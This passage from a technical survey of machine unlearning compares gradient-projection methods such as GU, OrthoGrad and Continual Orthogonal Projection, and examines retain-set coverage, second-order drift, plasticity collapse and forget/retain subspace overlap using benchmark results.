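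The repair part can undo some of the forgetting. In the earlier three-weight model, the gradient of the prediction loss was $(3, 4, 0)$ on the forget text and $(1, 0, 0)$ on the retain text. The forgetting part moves the weights by $\rho\,(0, 4, 0)$, which raises the loss on the forget text by $16\rho$. The repair part moves them by $\rho\,(-1, 0, 0)$, which lowers the loss on the retain text by $\rho$. It also lowers the loss on the forget text by $3\rho$, because the two gradients point partly the same way, so the net rise there is $13\rho$.

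GU also accounts for the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. This rescaling can stop a step from being orthogonal to the retain gradient. For example, a step of $(1, -1)$ is orthogonal to a retain gradient of $(1, 1)$, but if Adam shrinks the second entry tenfold, the step becomes $(1, -0.1)$ and its dot product with the retain gradient is 0.9. GU therefore replaces the ordinary dot product with $\langle u, v\rangle_H = u^\top H v$, where $H$ is a diagonal matrix built from Adam's estimates. In practice, it rescales the gradients with those estimates, projects them, reverses the rescaling and passes the result to Adam.

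Using Adam's geometry instead of ordinary dot products brings a modest benefit. Zhou and colleagues measured extraction strength, a score for how readily a model reproduces the recorded answers, on the TOFU authors that a three-billion-parameter Llama model was supposed to forget. SimNPO alone left a score of 0.39. Adding GU with ordinary dot products reduced it to 0.21, and adding GU with Adam's geometry reduced it to 0.17.

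The implementation protects much less than the full subspace $T_r$. It applies the projection only to the last few blocks of the network, the final normalisation and the output layer. For each weight matrix there, it stores a few directions taken from the gradients of whole mini-batches. The loss used to compute those gradients measures how far the model's token probabilities on retain text have moved from the original model's. These shortcuts keep the extra running time at 3% or less. In a test on a one-billion-weight model, storing one direction per matrix worked as well as storing 32, so the benefit there did not come from protecting retain examples individually.

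The published algorithm can also restore part of what the projection removes. Where the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs along a stored direction, it keeps the forget component, up to a total of half the length of the orthogonal part. Under the paper's update rule, a step that lowers the forget loss along such a direction raises the retain loss, although Zhou and colleagues describe these components as helpful to the retain loss. They concede in a remark in their proofs that a rule of this kind may lose the guarantee that the retain loss does not rise.

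### What the retain sample leaves unprotected

Projection protects knowledge missing from the retain set only to the extent that its gradients resemble those of the examples in the set. Suppose the three-weight model has another skill worth keeping, whose loss gradient is $(0, 1, 0)$, and the retain set contains no example of it. The projected ascent step, $\eta\,(0, 4, 0)$, raises the loss on that skill by $4\eta$, the same amount as the original step, $\eta\,(3, 4, 0)$.

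A batch of 256 retain examples rules out at most 256 update directions, but OrthoGrad's adapters for the vision transformer have 884,000 weights. The next step uses a different batch, so it may change the model's outputs on examples that the previous step protected. The method therefore depends on related examples having similar gradients.

For small images, this dependence seems justified. Shamsian and colleagues made a classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy after unlearning was 74.9% with 5,000 retained images and 75.7% with the entire remaining training set, so most of the retained data was evidently redundant. A classifier retrained without the class reached 74.2%. On ImageNet, OrthoGrad had the best combined score of the methods compared, with retain sets ranging from 1,000 to 200,000 images.

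A retain set from a different source gave less protection, even when it covered the same classes. Shamsian and colleagues replaced the retained CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The original classifier scored 82.0% on the ordinary test images but recognised only about half of these substitutes. With the substitutes as the retain set, test accuracy after forgetting a class was 68.9%, six points lower than with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. After forgetting random images, it was 68.4%, compared with 73.4%. OrthoGrad still did better than the other methods in this test.

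The mix of classes in each retain batch may also matter. When every retain batch contained only one class, OrthoGrad's error score, which combines lost test accuracy with incomplete forgetting, rose from 0.045 to 0.057. Shamsian and colleagues attribute this to less smooth optimisation. Another possible explanation is that each step protected only the class in its batch.

Some unlearning methods depend heavily on retained data. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a digit classifier on retained data and randomly relabelled forget data left accuracy on the remaining classes at 96.0%. Without the retained data, accuracy fell by more than 15 points. For a teacher–student method called BadT, removing the retained data lowered accuracy by 18 points when the model forgot one class and by 74 points when it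 forgot three.

Chen and colleagues replace the missing data with altered forget images. They change each image just enough for the classifier to assign it to its second most likely class, and record the layer inputs that the altered images produce. They then remove the part of each forgetting step that lies in the directions those inputs span. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer's accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 64.0% to 1.4%, while its accuracy on the other classes rose from 83.8% to 85.5%. The rise comes from a separate component of the method, which chooses training labels to benefit the remaining classes. The result still shows that a retain sample does not need to contain real data if it covers the right directions.

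In these experiments, the knowledge to retain consisted of about nine known classes. No comparable list exists for a language model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that GU needs a representative retain set, but their ablations vary the geometry, optimiser, random seed and number of stored directions, not the retain data. The problem is most serious for specialised knowledge close to the forget topic. If the retain set is Wikipedia text and the forget set is biology research papers, as in the WMDP experiments of Li and colleagues, legitimate laboratory knowledge may resemble the forget set more than the retain set. The projection would then do little to protect it, and a broad test such as MMLU might not reveal the loss.

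### Results on invented authors and hazardous knowledge

Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight objectives on TOFU, with three sizes of Llama model and three sizes of forget set, for a total of 72 comparisons. Extraction strength on the retained authors improved in 66 of them, and a combined measure of general usefulness improved in 62. The effect on forgetting was less consistent. Extraction strength on the forgotten authors fell in 38 comparisons, stayed the same in 13 and rose in 21. In 29 comparisons, no measure became worse.

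In the best cases, adding GU improved both forgetting and retention. When a three-billion-parameter model had to forget 5% of the authors, adding GU to SimNPO lowered extraction strength on those authors from 0.25 to 0.11 and raised it on the retained authors from 0.61 to 0.80. A model never trained on any of the authors scored 0.07 on the forgotten ones.

The results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions were very different. Before unlearning, the Zephyr model scored 44.5% on those questions and 58.5% on MMLU. SatImp, UNDIAL, WGA and CEU are other objectives, which reweight the loss or reshape the model's predictions.

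| Objective | WMDP-Cyber, alone | WMDP-Cyber, with GU | MMLU, alone | MMLU, with GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 24.2% | 23.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% |
| NPO | 34.6% | 36.7% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| SimNPO | 41.9% | 41.8% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| SatImp | 41.8% | 41.6% | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| UNDIAL | 38.3% | 37.9% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| WGA | 24.6% | 38.2% | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| CEU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 26.9% | 26.9% |

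SimNPO alone hardly made the model forget anything, and adding GU improved forgetting by only 0.15 percentage points, or about three questions out of 1,990. (The introduction to Zhou and colleagues' paper gives the improvement as 0.36%, which is the relative reduction.) When GU was added to NPO, the model regained two points of hazardous knowledge and one point of general knowledge.

WGA shows this tradeoff most clearly. On its own, it reduced both scores to chance, so the low cybersecurity score reflected general damage to the model. With GU, the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge, but its cybersecurity score fell only about a third of the way to chance. GU worked best with gradient difference, where it kept the cybersecurity score at chance and raised the MMLU score by 1.7 points, though the MMLU score was still nine points below the original model's.

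On WMDP, then, GU mostly made models retain more and forget less, and seldom improved the trade-off between the two. One likely reason the results differ from those on TOFU is how the models acquired the knowledge. Models learn about the TOFU authors through fine-tuning, and the retain set contains the other authors from the same collection. They learn the hazardous knowledge in WMDP during pre-training, along with everything else. Results on MUSE, a benchmark of books and news articles, are consistent with this explanation. The model had also learned that material through fine-tuning, and adding GU to SimNPO on the books lowered extraction strength from 0.14 to 0.08 while raising the score for retained answers from 0.51 to 0.60.

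Low gradient overlap is a less convincing explanation. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a high cosine between the average forget and retain gradients on TOFU. An unprojected forgetting step does considerable damage to retained knowledge there, so a projection has more damage to prevent.

Cai and colleagues also compared OrthoGrad and GU on image classifiers, using ordinary dot products for GU. Both methods then project against the same per-sample gradients. The average retain gradient lies in the span of those gradients, so GU's update is OrthoGrad's with $\alpha$ fixed at one half and the learning rate doubled. When the task was to forget random CIFAR-100 images, a retrained classifier recognised 77.7% of them. OrthoGrad's classifier recognised 76.7%, but its test accuracy was 7.6 points below the retrained one's. GU's classifier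 still recognised 96.5%, so it had forgotten very little, and its test accuracy was 3.6 points below. Because both methods used the same projection, the difference in forgetting came from the learning rate and the balance between the forgetting and repair parts of the update.

The forgetting objective matters too. RMU, which acts on hidden states and uses no projection, had brought Zephyr to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by one point. Cai and colleagues applied UAM, another method without projection, to hidden states. UAM temporarily moves the weights in the direction that raises the forget loss, then computes the retain gradient at that point. It reached 23.3% on cybersecurity and 56.4% on MMLU. Their method, ROSU, makes the temporary move orthogonal to the average retain gradient and adds a forgetting step in the same direction.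 It reached 24.6% and 57.0%. Both cybersecurity scores are at chance, so ROSU's changes improved on UAM by about half a point on MMLU.

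## What the orthogonality guarantee covers

A retain-orthogonal update leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. That is a statement about one short step, and a Taylor expansion gives the part it leaves out. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, derive the expansion for a step $-\eta\,\bar g_f$, where $\bar g_f$ is the gradient of the forgetting objective after projection against the average retain gradient $g_r$:

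$$\Delta L_r = -\eta\,(g_r \cdot \bar g_f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, \bar g_f^{\top} H_r\, \bar g_f + o(\eta^2)$$

The Hessian $H_r$, the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, describes how the retain gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is zero because the two vectors are orthogonal. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate and depends on the curvature of the retain loss in the direction of the step. If that curvature is positive, the retain loss rises.

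First-order protection is still useful. When Yan and colleagues made a model forget text from the Harry Potter books, it scored 49.6 on retained knowledge with the projection and 32.6 without.

### How drift adds up

Unlearning takes many steps, and the total drift depends on whether the method recomputes the protected directions. For example, the earlier three-weight model could have a constant forget gradient of $(3, 4, 0)$ and a retain loss of $w_1 + \tfrac12 w_2^2$. The weights start at zero, where the retain gradient is $(1, 0, 0)$. A projected ascent step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by $(0, 0.04, 0)$ and raises the retain loss by only 0.0008. The table shows the result of 100 steps.

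| Update | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unprojected | 25 | 11 |
| Projected against the initial retain gradient | 16 | 8 |
| Projected against a recomputed retain gradient | about 2.6 | about 0.01 |

With a fixed retain gradient, every step moves the second weight in the same direction. The increase in retain loss is proportional to the square of the distance travelled, so 100 steps raise the loss 10,000 times as much as one step. Recomputing the gradient prevents most of this increase. After one step the retain gradient is $(1, 0.04, 0)$, and the next projection adds a small compensating movement along the first weight. The weights then stay close to a curve on which the retain loss is constant. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would halve the remaining drift.

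The recomputed version also forgets much less. As the second weight grows, the retain gradient turns towards the forget gradient, and the projection removes more of each step. At $w_2 = 4/3$ the two gradients are parallel, so forgetting stops.

If a model's outputs were linear in its weights, a first-order guarantee would hold however far the weights moved. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that OGD is robust to forgetting in this case, called the neural tangent kernel regime. Real networks depart from this regime. Farajtabar and colleagues suggested also storing higher-order derivatives, which would describe old tasks more accurately but take more memory.

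### When curvature does most of the damage

At a minimum of the retain loss, the average retain gradient is zero, so a small step in any direction leaves the loss unchanged to first order, with or without projection. Any increase in the loss comes from curvature.

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in networks that learn one task and then another. The first-order term explained little of the rise in the old task's loss, and sometimes predicted a fall. The second-order term accounted for the rise, especially early in training. Nearly 10% of the new task's weight change, by squared length, lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature of the old task's loss. This alignment made forgetting about a thousand times worse than random weight changes of the same size would have.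 The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to the structure of trained networks, whose weight matrices act mainly on a few directions. A layer's gradient is the product $\delta x^\top$, and methods such as GPM constrain only the input $x$. Constraining $\delta$ as well reduced forgetting by a further 8.1% and raised final accuracy by 5.9%. These results are for learning new tasks, and the effect may be larger or smaller in unlearning.

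Protecting the model's outputs limits the effect of curvature better than protecting its average loss. If an update leaves the outputs on an example unchanged to first order, most of the second-order change in that example's loss also vanishes, provided the model already predicts the example well. *PLATE* (2026) proves a similar result for continual learning, where the worst curvature within a set of permitted updates is small if those updates barely change the outputs on old data. This favours methods that project out layer inputs or output gradients over methods that project out a single average loss gradient.

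### Continual Orthogonal Projection

Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which Belieni and colleagues published in October 2026, has both a first-order guarantee and an exact one. It protects earlier deletions rather than a retain set. COP is for models that receive a series of deletion requests that all change the same weights. A new request can restore what an earlier one removed, or push the earlier forgetting further than intended and harm other abilities. COP therefore tries to keep each earlier request's forgetting loss from rising or falling far from its value when that request ended.

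For each linear layer, COP stores an orthonormal basis $V$ of the inputs that earlier forget sets produced. During a new request it computes the gradient $G$ of the combined forget and retain loss, and updates the layer's weights by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, G\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

The formula is GPM's, with deleted material in place of old tasks. COP projects both the retain and forget parts of the gradient, because training on the retain set could otherwise bring deleted material back. Only the ordinary retain loss protects the retained knowledge. When the request ends, COP adds the main new input directions to $V$, as GPM does after each task.

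Under the first-order result, a small step leaves the earlier forgetting losses unchanged to first order if the basis covers the inputs behind them. The step cannot undo earlier drift. The exact result is much stronger. Under three conditions, the model's output on a protected example stays identical through all later requests, whatever the learning rate. The proof is the same layer-by-layer argument as for GPM. Operations with no trainable weights of their own, such as attention, also produce unchanged outputs when their inputs are unchanged. The argument uses no Taylor expansion, so it leaves no second-order remainder.

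### The conditions for exact protection

The guarantee requires the projection to be applied to the change that the optimiser actually makes to the weights. Belieni and colleagues instead projected the gradient and then passed it to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam rescales the projected gradient, which can make the step change the output on protected inputs again. GU's modified dot product addresses this problem. Weight decay also breaks the condition, because it shrinks all the weights and so changes the output on protected inputs. In these experiments, however, it shrank the weights by no more than 0.005%, given a decay coefficient of 0.01, a learning rate of at most 0.00005 and about 100 steps in total on TOFU.

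The guarantee also requires that training change only linear weights and that every update to them be projected, so embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), normalisation parameters and biases must stay frozen. If a word's embedding changes, the first layer receives a different input for every text containing that word, and the stored basis may not cover the new input. The experiments trained the full model and did not project updates to the embeddings or normalisation parameters.

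Finally, every layer input that the protected example produces must lie in the stored subspace. But COP compresses each request by discarding some directions. On TOFU, Belieni and colleagues tried keeping enough directions to account for 90%, 95% or 99% of the inputs' squared length, and the main experiments allowed at most 256 new directions per layer and request. Later updates can change the outputs along the discarded directions, and these changes can accumulate. A paraphrase of a forgotten question is outside the forget set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it even if it covers the original question.

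The experiments thus relaxed all three conditions, and Belieni and colleagues describe the protection they observed as approximate.

### Capacity over repeated requests

As with GPM, the stored basis only grows and can fill a layer's whole input space. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, eight requests that each added the maximum of 256 directions would fill that space, and the layer could not change again.

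A request can also fail when plenty of free space remains. If its inputs to a layer already lie in that layer's stored subspace, the projected gradient for the layer is zero. Suppose an earlier request deleted one fact about a person, and a later request targets another fact whose text produces nearly the same layer inputs. The projection that protects the first deletion would also prevent the second fact from being deleted.

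Stronger compression delays both problems but weakens the protection. In a test on TOFU, Belieni and colleagues limited each request to 16, 64 or 256 new directions. Larger limits preserved more of the model's other abilities and hardly changed the forgetting scores. Capacity was therefore not a serious constraint over five requests, but the test is weak evidence about fifty.

### Results on TOFU and RWKU

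On TOFU, Belieni and colleagues deleted knowledge of ten invented authors in five requests of two authors each. RWKU tests knowledge the model acquired during pre-training about 200 real, well-known people. For this benchmark, they deleted knowledge of twenty people in five requests of four and used questions about the other 180 as the retain set. They tested COP with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and IDK, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. All four methods included a retain loss, so "gradient ascent" here is what earlier sections called gradient difference.

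The table shows scores after the fifth request. Utility combines several measures of retained knowledge, and its scale differs between the two benchmarks. Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens, so a lower score means more forgetting. Before unlearning, utility was 0.599 on TOFU and 0.497 on RWKU, and exact memorisation was 0.97 and 0.66.

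| Benchmark and objective | Utility, alone | Utility, with COP | Memorisation, alone | Memorisation, with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (1B), gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| TOFU (1B), NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| TOFU (1B), SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| TOFU (1B), IDK | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| RWKU (3B), gradient ascent | 0.366 | 0.485 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
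| RWKU (3B), NPO | 0.603 | 0.605 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| RWKU (3B), SimNPO | 0.620 | 0.720 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| RWKU (3B), IDK | 0.559 | 0.569 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

COP's clearest benefit was preventing collapse. On TOFU, gradient ascent and IDK severely damaged the one-billion-weight model, and their low memorisation scores partly reflect that damage. With COP, both kept most of the model's utility. The pattern was the same for the three-billion-weight model on TOFU, where gradient ascent alone ended with a utility of 0.224 and exact memorisation of 0.12, compared with 0.566 and 0.71 when COP was added. Two earlier methods for repeated requests did worse on the smaller model. O³ kept utility at 0.576 but left exact memorisation at 0.84, and ALKN's utility fell to 0.004.

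These gains in utility do not follow from either guarantee, because both concern the deleted examples. A likely explanation is that questions about different people produce similar layer inputs. Once COP has blocked the directions that one request used, updates for later requests cannot move the weights further along them, which also protects retained knowledge that depends on the same directions.

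Some of the smaller differences may come from tuning rather than from COP. The basis is empty during the first request, so COP cannot affect it. Yet after that request on RWKU, a score for how much of the correct answer the NPO model still reproduced was 0.28 without COP and 0.04 with it. Belieni and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, and the choice of settings must account for most of this gap. The RWKU utility scores are also inflated because they include retain questions the models trained on, which helps explain why most of them are higher than the original model's.

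The experiments used one random seed and models of at most three billion weights. They measured forgetting on the same questions used for unlearning and included no relearning tests or attempts to extract the deleted answers. Belieni and colleagues warn against treating COP as certified deletion.

### Plasticity collapse

Repeated unlearning can become less effective even without a projection that closes off directions. Shi, Xu and colleagues applied five unlearning methods, none of which used a growing protected subspace, to long series of deletion requests in image classifiers (*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, August 2026). They found that later requests removed less (forward failure) and that some forgotten material came back without further training on it (backward failure).

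In one set of experiments, each request covered a random 1% of the training images. The classifier's accuracy on the last set of images it was supposed to forget was on average about 33.2% higher than when the same method handled a single request. SalUn changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. When each request covered a whole class, SalUn kept forgetting new classes fairly well, but the classifier regained the ability to recognise many of the classes from requests 35 to 60.

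Shi and colleagues explain both failures with a linear model trained on squared error. For a single gradient step per request, the weights follow

$$\theta_t = (I + M_t^F - \lambda M_t^R)\,\theta_{t-1} - c_t$$

Here $M_t^F$ and $M_t^R$ are the learning rate times the curvatures of the forget and retain losses, $\lambda$ is the weight of the retain loss, and $c_t$ depends on the data. Suppose all requests share a subspace that these updates map into itself, and that $M_t^F$ exceeds $\lambda M_t^R$ there by at least $\rho$. Then $n$ requests multiply any component in that subspace by at least $(1+\rho)^n$. With $\rho = 0.05$ and sixty requests, the factor is about 19. Later updates can keep the weights from growing without limit only by avoiding the shared subspace, which weakens new deletions, or by canceling earlier movement within it, which can undo earlier deletions.

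The growth result is a theorem, but inferring the two failures from it requires assuming that the model remains usable. The model could instead break down, as models often do under gradient ascent. The measurements do fit the explanation, though. As forgetting got worse, the updates became shorter and a smaller share of each lay along the main shared direction.

COP would prevent backward failure if its conditions held, but it restricts later updates to do this, so forward failure becomes more likely as the basis fills. Five requests are too few to show how serious this problem is, and Shi and colleagues did not test language models.

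### Loss and behaviour

A guarantee about the loss is weaker than one about the model's behaviour. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct next token and 0.3 and 0.1 to two wrong ones. If the two wrong probabilities swap, the loss stays at 0.51, but the model's outputs change. A projection that protects only the retain loss allows such changes, whereas COP's exact result rules them out for the examples it covers.

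*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, October 2026) compared unlearned classifiers with one retrained without the forget set. In one experiment, a small network had to forget all images of one handwritten digit. Four methods produced networks with almost the same loss on those images, between 4.37 and 4.40, and none of the networks recognised any of them. But the typical difference from the retrained network's logits ranged from 0.009 for SimNPO to 0.509 for a projection method, a factor of about 58. On the retained images, the difference was 0.031 for the gradient difference method and 0.440 for the projection method.

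The method removed the span of 64 retain gradients from the whole update, including the part that trains on retained data, so it may have blocked the ordinary retraining that brought the other networks close to the reference. Its larger gap from the reference therefore does not show that projection itself disturbs retained outputs. SimNPO came closest largely because its forgetting term had almost stopped having any effect. In a separate test that started from the retrained network, the projection method changed the outputs 7 to 15 times less than Zhao and colleagues' formula predicted for an unprojected update. Zhao and colleagues note that removing sampled loss gradients does not guarantee unchanged outputs on retained data, and that their comparison does not identify the cause of the larger gap.

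## Overlap between forget and retain subspaces

A projection that fully protects retained knowledge can still fail, because it may also remove most of the forgetting step. The amount removed depends on overlap, the degree to which forget and retain data share directions in a network. Many papers call this entanglement. Researchers measure overlap in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

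### Measures of overlap

The simplest measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between the average forget gradient and the average retain gradient. If both come from the ordinary prediction loss, a positive cosine means that gradient ascent on the forget set also raises the retain loss. Cai and colleagues found a positive cosine in every setting they measured. It was low when an image classifier had to forget a whole class, but high when the classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training images and when a language model had to forget TOFU's invented authors. This is unsurprising, since randomly chosen images resemble the ones that remain. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a classifier's internal features, where principal components separated a forgotten class clearly from the remaining images but separated individually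 chosen images much less well.

A forgetting step can be orthogonal to the average retain gradient and still overlap with the gradients of individual retain examples. In the earlier example with two retain gradients, the step is orthogonal to their average but lies entirely in their span.

Zhou and colleagues define entanglement as the length of the forget gradient's component inside the retain subspace, the component that their method, GU, removes. Dividing this length by the length of the whole gradient gives the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. This cosine depends on the size of the protected subspace. A vector with a random direction in $n$ dimensions has, on average, a fraction $k/n$ of its squared length inside any given $k$-dimensional subspace. A method that protects 1,000 of a layer's 4,000 input directions would therefore remove about a quarter of an unrelated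 update's squared length.

Principal angles compare two whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Doan and colleagues used it in their bound on forgetting between tasks. Each later angle is the smallest between directions orthogonal to those already paired. If the columns of $Q_f$ and $Q_r$ are orthonormal bases of the forget and retain subspaces, the singular values of $Q_f^{\top} Q_r$ are the cosines of these angles.

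In *EASE*, Ding, Wu and Huang (2026) computed the angles between the update subspaces of ten clients that trained an image–text model together, sharing only weight updates, not data. Each subspace consisted of the ten main directions of a client's updates. The average similarity between two clients' subspaces was 0.49, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. In all five pairs they examined closely, the angles ranged from small to large, so the two clients shared some directions almost completely and others hardly at all.

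Principal angles ignore how much of the forget gradient lies along each direction. Suppose a model has three weights, and the forget subspace spans the first and second while the retain subspace spans the first and third. The cosines of the angles are 1 and 0 whatever the gradient is, but projection would remove all of a forget gradient of $(3, 0, 0)$, none of $(0, 4, 0)$ and part of $(3, 4, 0)$. The angles also cover only the directions included in the two subspaces. *Unmerge* (2026) uses the subspaces spanned by forget and retain activations to derive an upper limit on how much an unlearning change disturbs a model's response to retain inputs. The limit has a separate term for retain directions outside the main subspace, because a change orthogonal to that subspace can still disturb them.

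Other measures treat the forget and retain activations as two clouds of points, with one point per text. Some compute the distance between the clouds, and others compare that distance with the spread within each cloud. These measures take little compute because they need no gradients, but a large distance does not guarantee that the clouds use different directions. If every forget activation is $(1, 0)$ and every retain activation is $(-1, 0)$, the clouds are well separated but span the same line. A method that projects the directions of retained layer inputs out of the update would then block the whole forgetting update.

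Clouds that coincide can be misleading too. The gradient for one token in a linear layer is $\delta x^{\top}$, so for one forget token and one retain token

$$\langle \delta_f x_f^{\top},\, \delta_r x_r^{\top}\rangle = (\delta_f \cdot \delta_r)\,(x_f \cdot x_r)$$

The cosine between the two gradients is therefore the cosine between the inputs $x$ multiplied by the cosine between the output-side vectors $\delta$. If the output-side vectors are orthogonal, so are the gradients, even when the inputs are identical.

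### How the angle limits a projected step

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the forget gradient $g_f$ and the retain subspace. Projection leaves a vector $\bar g_f$ of length $\lVert g_f\rVert \sin\theta$, and one ascent step raises the forget loss, to first order, by

$$\eta\, g_f \cdot \bar g_f = \eta\,\lVert g_f \rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

One factor of $\sin\theta$ appears because the projected step is shorter, and the other because it no longer points in the direction that increases the forget loss fastest. Restoring the step to its original length removes the first factor. Cai and colleagues derive the resulting single-factor version for their method ROSU, which fixes the step length. The table gives forgetting as a share of what an unprojected step achieves. Its last column shows how long a projected step must be, relative to an unprojected one, to produce the same forgetting.

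| Angle | Same learning rate | Same step length | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 60° | 75% | 87% | 1.2 |
| 30° | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 10° | 3% | 17% | 5.8 |
| 2.56° | 0.2% | 4.5% | 22 |

Zhou and colleagues argue that projection does not weaken forgetting, because the projected step still improves the forgetting objective unless the forget gradient lies entirely inside the retain subspace. They are right about the direction of the change, but the change can be tiny. A larger learning rate can compensate, but the second-order rise in retain loss grows with the square of the step's length. Assuming the retain loss curves equally in both directions, matching the unprojected step would multiply that rise by about 33 when the forget gradient is 10 degrees from the retain subspace, and by about 500 at 2.56 degrees.

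Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, measured a cosine of 0.999 between the average forget and retain gradients in a small image classifier, which corresponds to an angle of 2.56 degrees. They were studying grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and begins to generalise well only after a long plateau. They compared the gradient directions before and after this transition on CIFAR-10, in a ResNet and a simpler convolutional network. They did not project the gradients, so the last column below is a calculation from their cosines.

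| Network | Cosine | Angle | Forgetting left at the same learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, before | 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.2% |
| Simple network, before | 0.990 | 8.1° | 2% |
| Simple network, after | 0.521 | 59° | 73% |
| ResNet, after | 0.426 | 65° | 82% |

The smallest figure is approximate, because a cosine that rounds to 0.999 could leave between 0.1% and 0.3%. The contrast between the checkpoints is still very large. It also appears in centered kernel alignment, a measure of how similar two sets of representations are, which fell from 0.459 to 0.129.

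Whether the smaller overlap improved unlearning depended on the method. Liang and Li made the ResNet forget 15% of the images in two classes. With ∇τ, which combines ascent on forget images with training on retained ones, the earlier checkpoint lost 17 points of accuracy on retained images and 29 on forgotten ones. The later checkpoint lost 16 and 53, so it forgot much more with about the same loss on retained images. With plain gradient ascent, the earlier checkpoint lost 4 points on retained images and 11 on forgotten ones, while the later one lost 19 and 29. The later checkpoint had also trained far longer and began unlearning with perfect accuracy on both sets, so overlap was not the only difference.

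The angle also changes during unlearning. Mandal and Gottwald made an image generator replace golden retrievers with labradors and tracked the cosine between the forget and retain gradients. On average, the cosine fell as forgetting progressed, even with gradient surgery, which does not push the gradients apart. The gradients can also become more aligned if forgetting moves the weights to where the retain loss is steeper in the same direction. Shamsian and colleagues worried that close alignment would weaken OrthoGrad, so they checked the cosine while a ResNet forgot ImageNet images. It was consistently non-zero, which they took as a sign that the gradients were not highly aligned. But a non-zero cosine shows only that the gradients are not orthogonal, so they could still be highly aligned.

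A projection method can still forget when overlap is high if it takes enough steps or large enough ones. Cai and colleagues tested a projection in the style of PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, on TOFU, where they had found high overlap. It scored 0.98 for removing memorised answers, while a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors scored 0.35, so it forgot far more than necessary. Its utility also fell to 0.61, from 1.00 for the original model.

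Their image experiments show that overlap is a poor predictor of how well a projection method will do. They scored each method by adding up its differences in accuracy from a retrained classifier on retained, forgotten and test images. On CIFAR-100, the PCGrad-style projection's total difference was 5.5 points when forgetting a class and 11.8 points when forgetting random images, the task with more overlap. OrthoGrad's total was 10.5 points for the class and 8.9 for the random images. Forgetting a class requires a much larger change in behaviour than forgetting random images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

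### Directions on which the two objectives conflict

A single angle for the whole network may hide that forgetting and retention agree along some directions and conflict along others. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses these directions one at a time. A layer's gradient is $G_u = G_f + G_r$, where $G_f$ comes from a forgetting loss that falls as the model forgets and $G_r$ comes from the retain loss. The singular value decomposition splits $G_u$ into components $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, each with an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. The cosine between $G_f v_i$ and $G_r v_i$ measures how well forgetting and retention align along $v_i$. Both losses should fall, so a negative cosine here means conflict.

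Bai and colleagues prove that a short enough step along a component with sufficiently negative alignment improves one loss and worsens the other. They also show that conflict tends to occur in the weak components. Because $\sigma_i u_i = G_f v_i + G_r v_i$, the strength $\sigma_i$ can be small while the two terms on the right are large only if those terms nearly cancel.

For example, let $G_f v_i = (5, 0)$ and $G_r v_i = (-4, 0)$. Their sum is $(1, 0)$, so the component has strength 1. A step against it lowers the forgetting loss by $5\eta$ but raises the retain loss by $4\eta$. If $G_r v_i$ were $(4, 0)$, the strength would be 9 and the same kind of step would lower both losses. Spectral saliency unlearning therefore discards the weak components of the gradient at each step. When a classifier had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, its average difference from a retrained classifier was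 1.10 points with this method and 1.21 with SalUn, the best earlier method tested.

The proofs assume smooth losses, whose gradients cannot change arbitrarily fast, and treat one component at a time. The claim that stronger components are better aligned also requires the projected forget and retain gradients to have comparable spectra. Bai and colleagues intend the theory to describe the trade-off, not to predict how well a complete unlearning run will work.

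Their result also leaves more room for projection than the word "conflict" suggests, because it fixes the output direction $u_i$ as well as the input direction. If the forget part in the example were $G_f v_i = (5, 1)$, its cosine with $(-4, 0)$ would be $-0.98$, a severe conflict, but a step along the second output would improve forgetting and leave the retain loss unchanged to first order. Projection would produce that step, but at the same learning rate it would achieve only 1/26, or about 4%, of the forgetting from following $G_f v_i$ alone.

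### Coherence and resistance to forgetting

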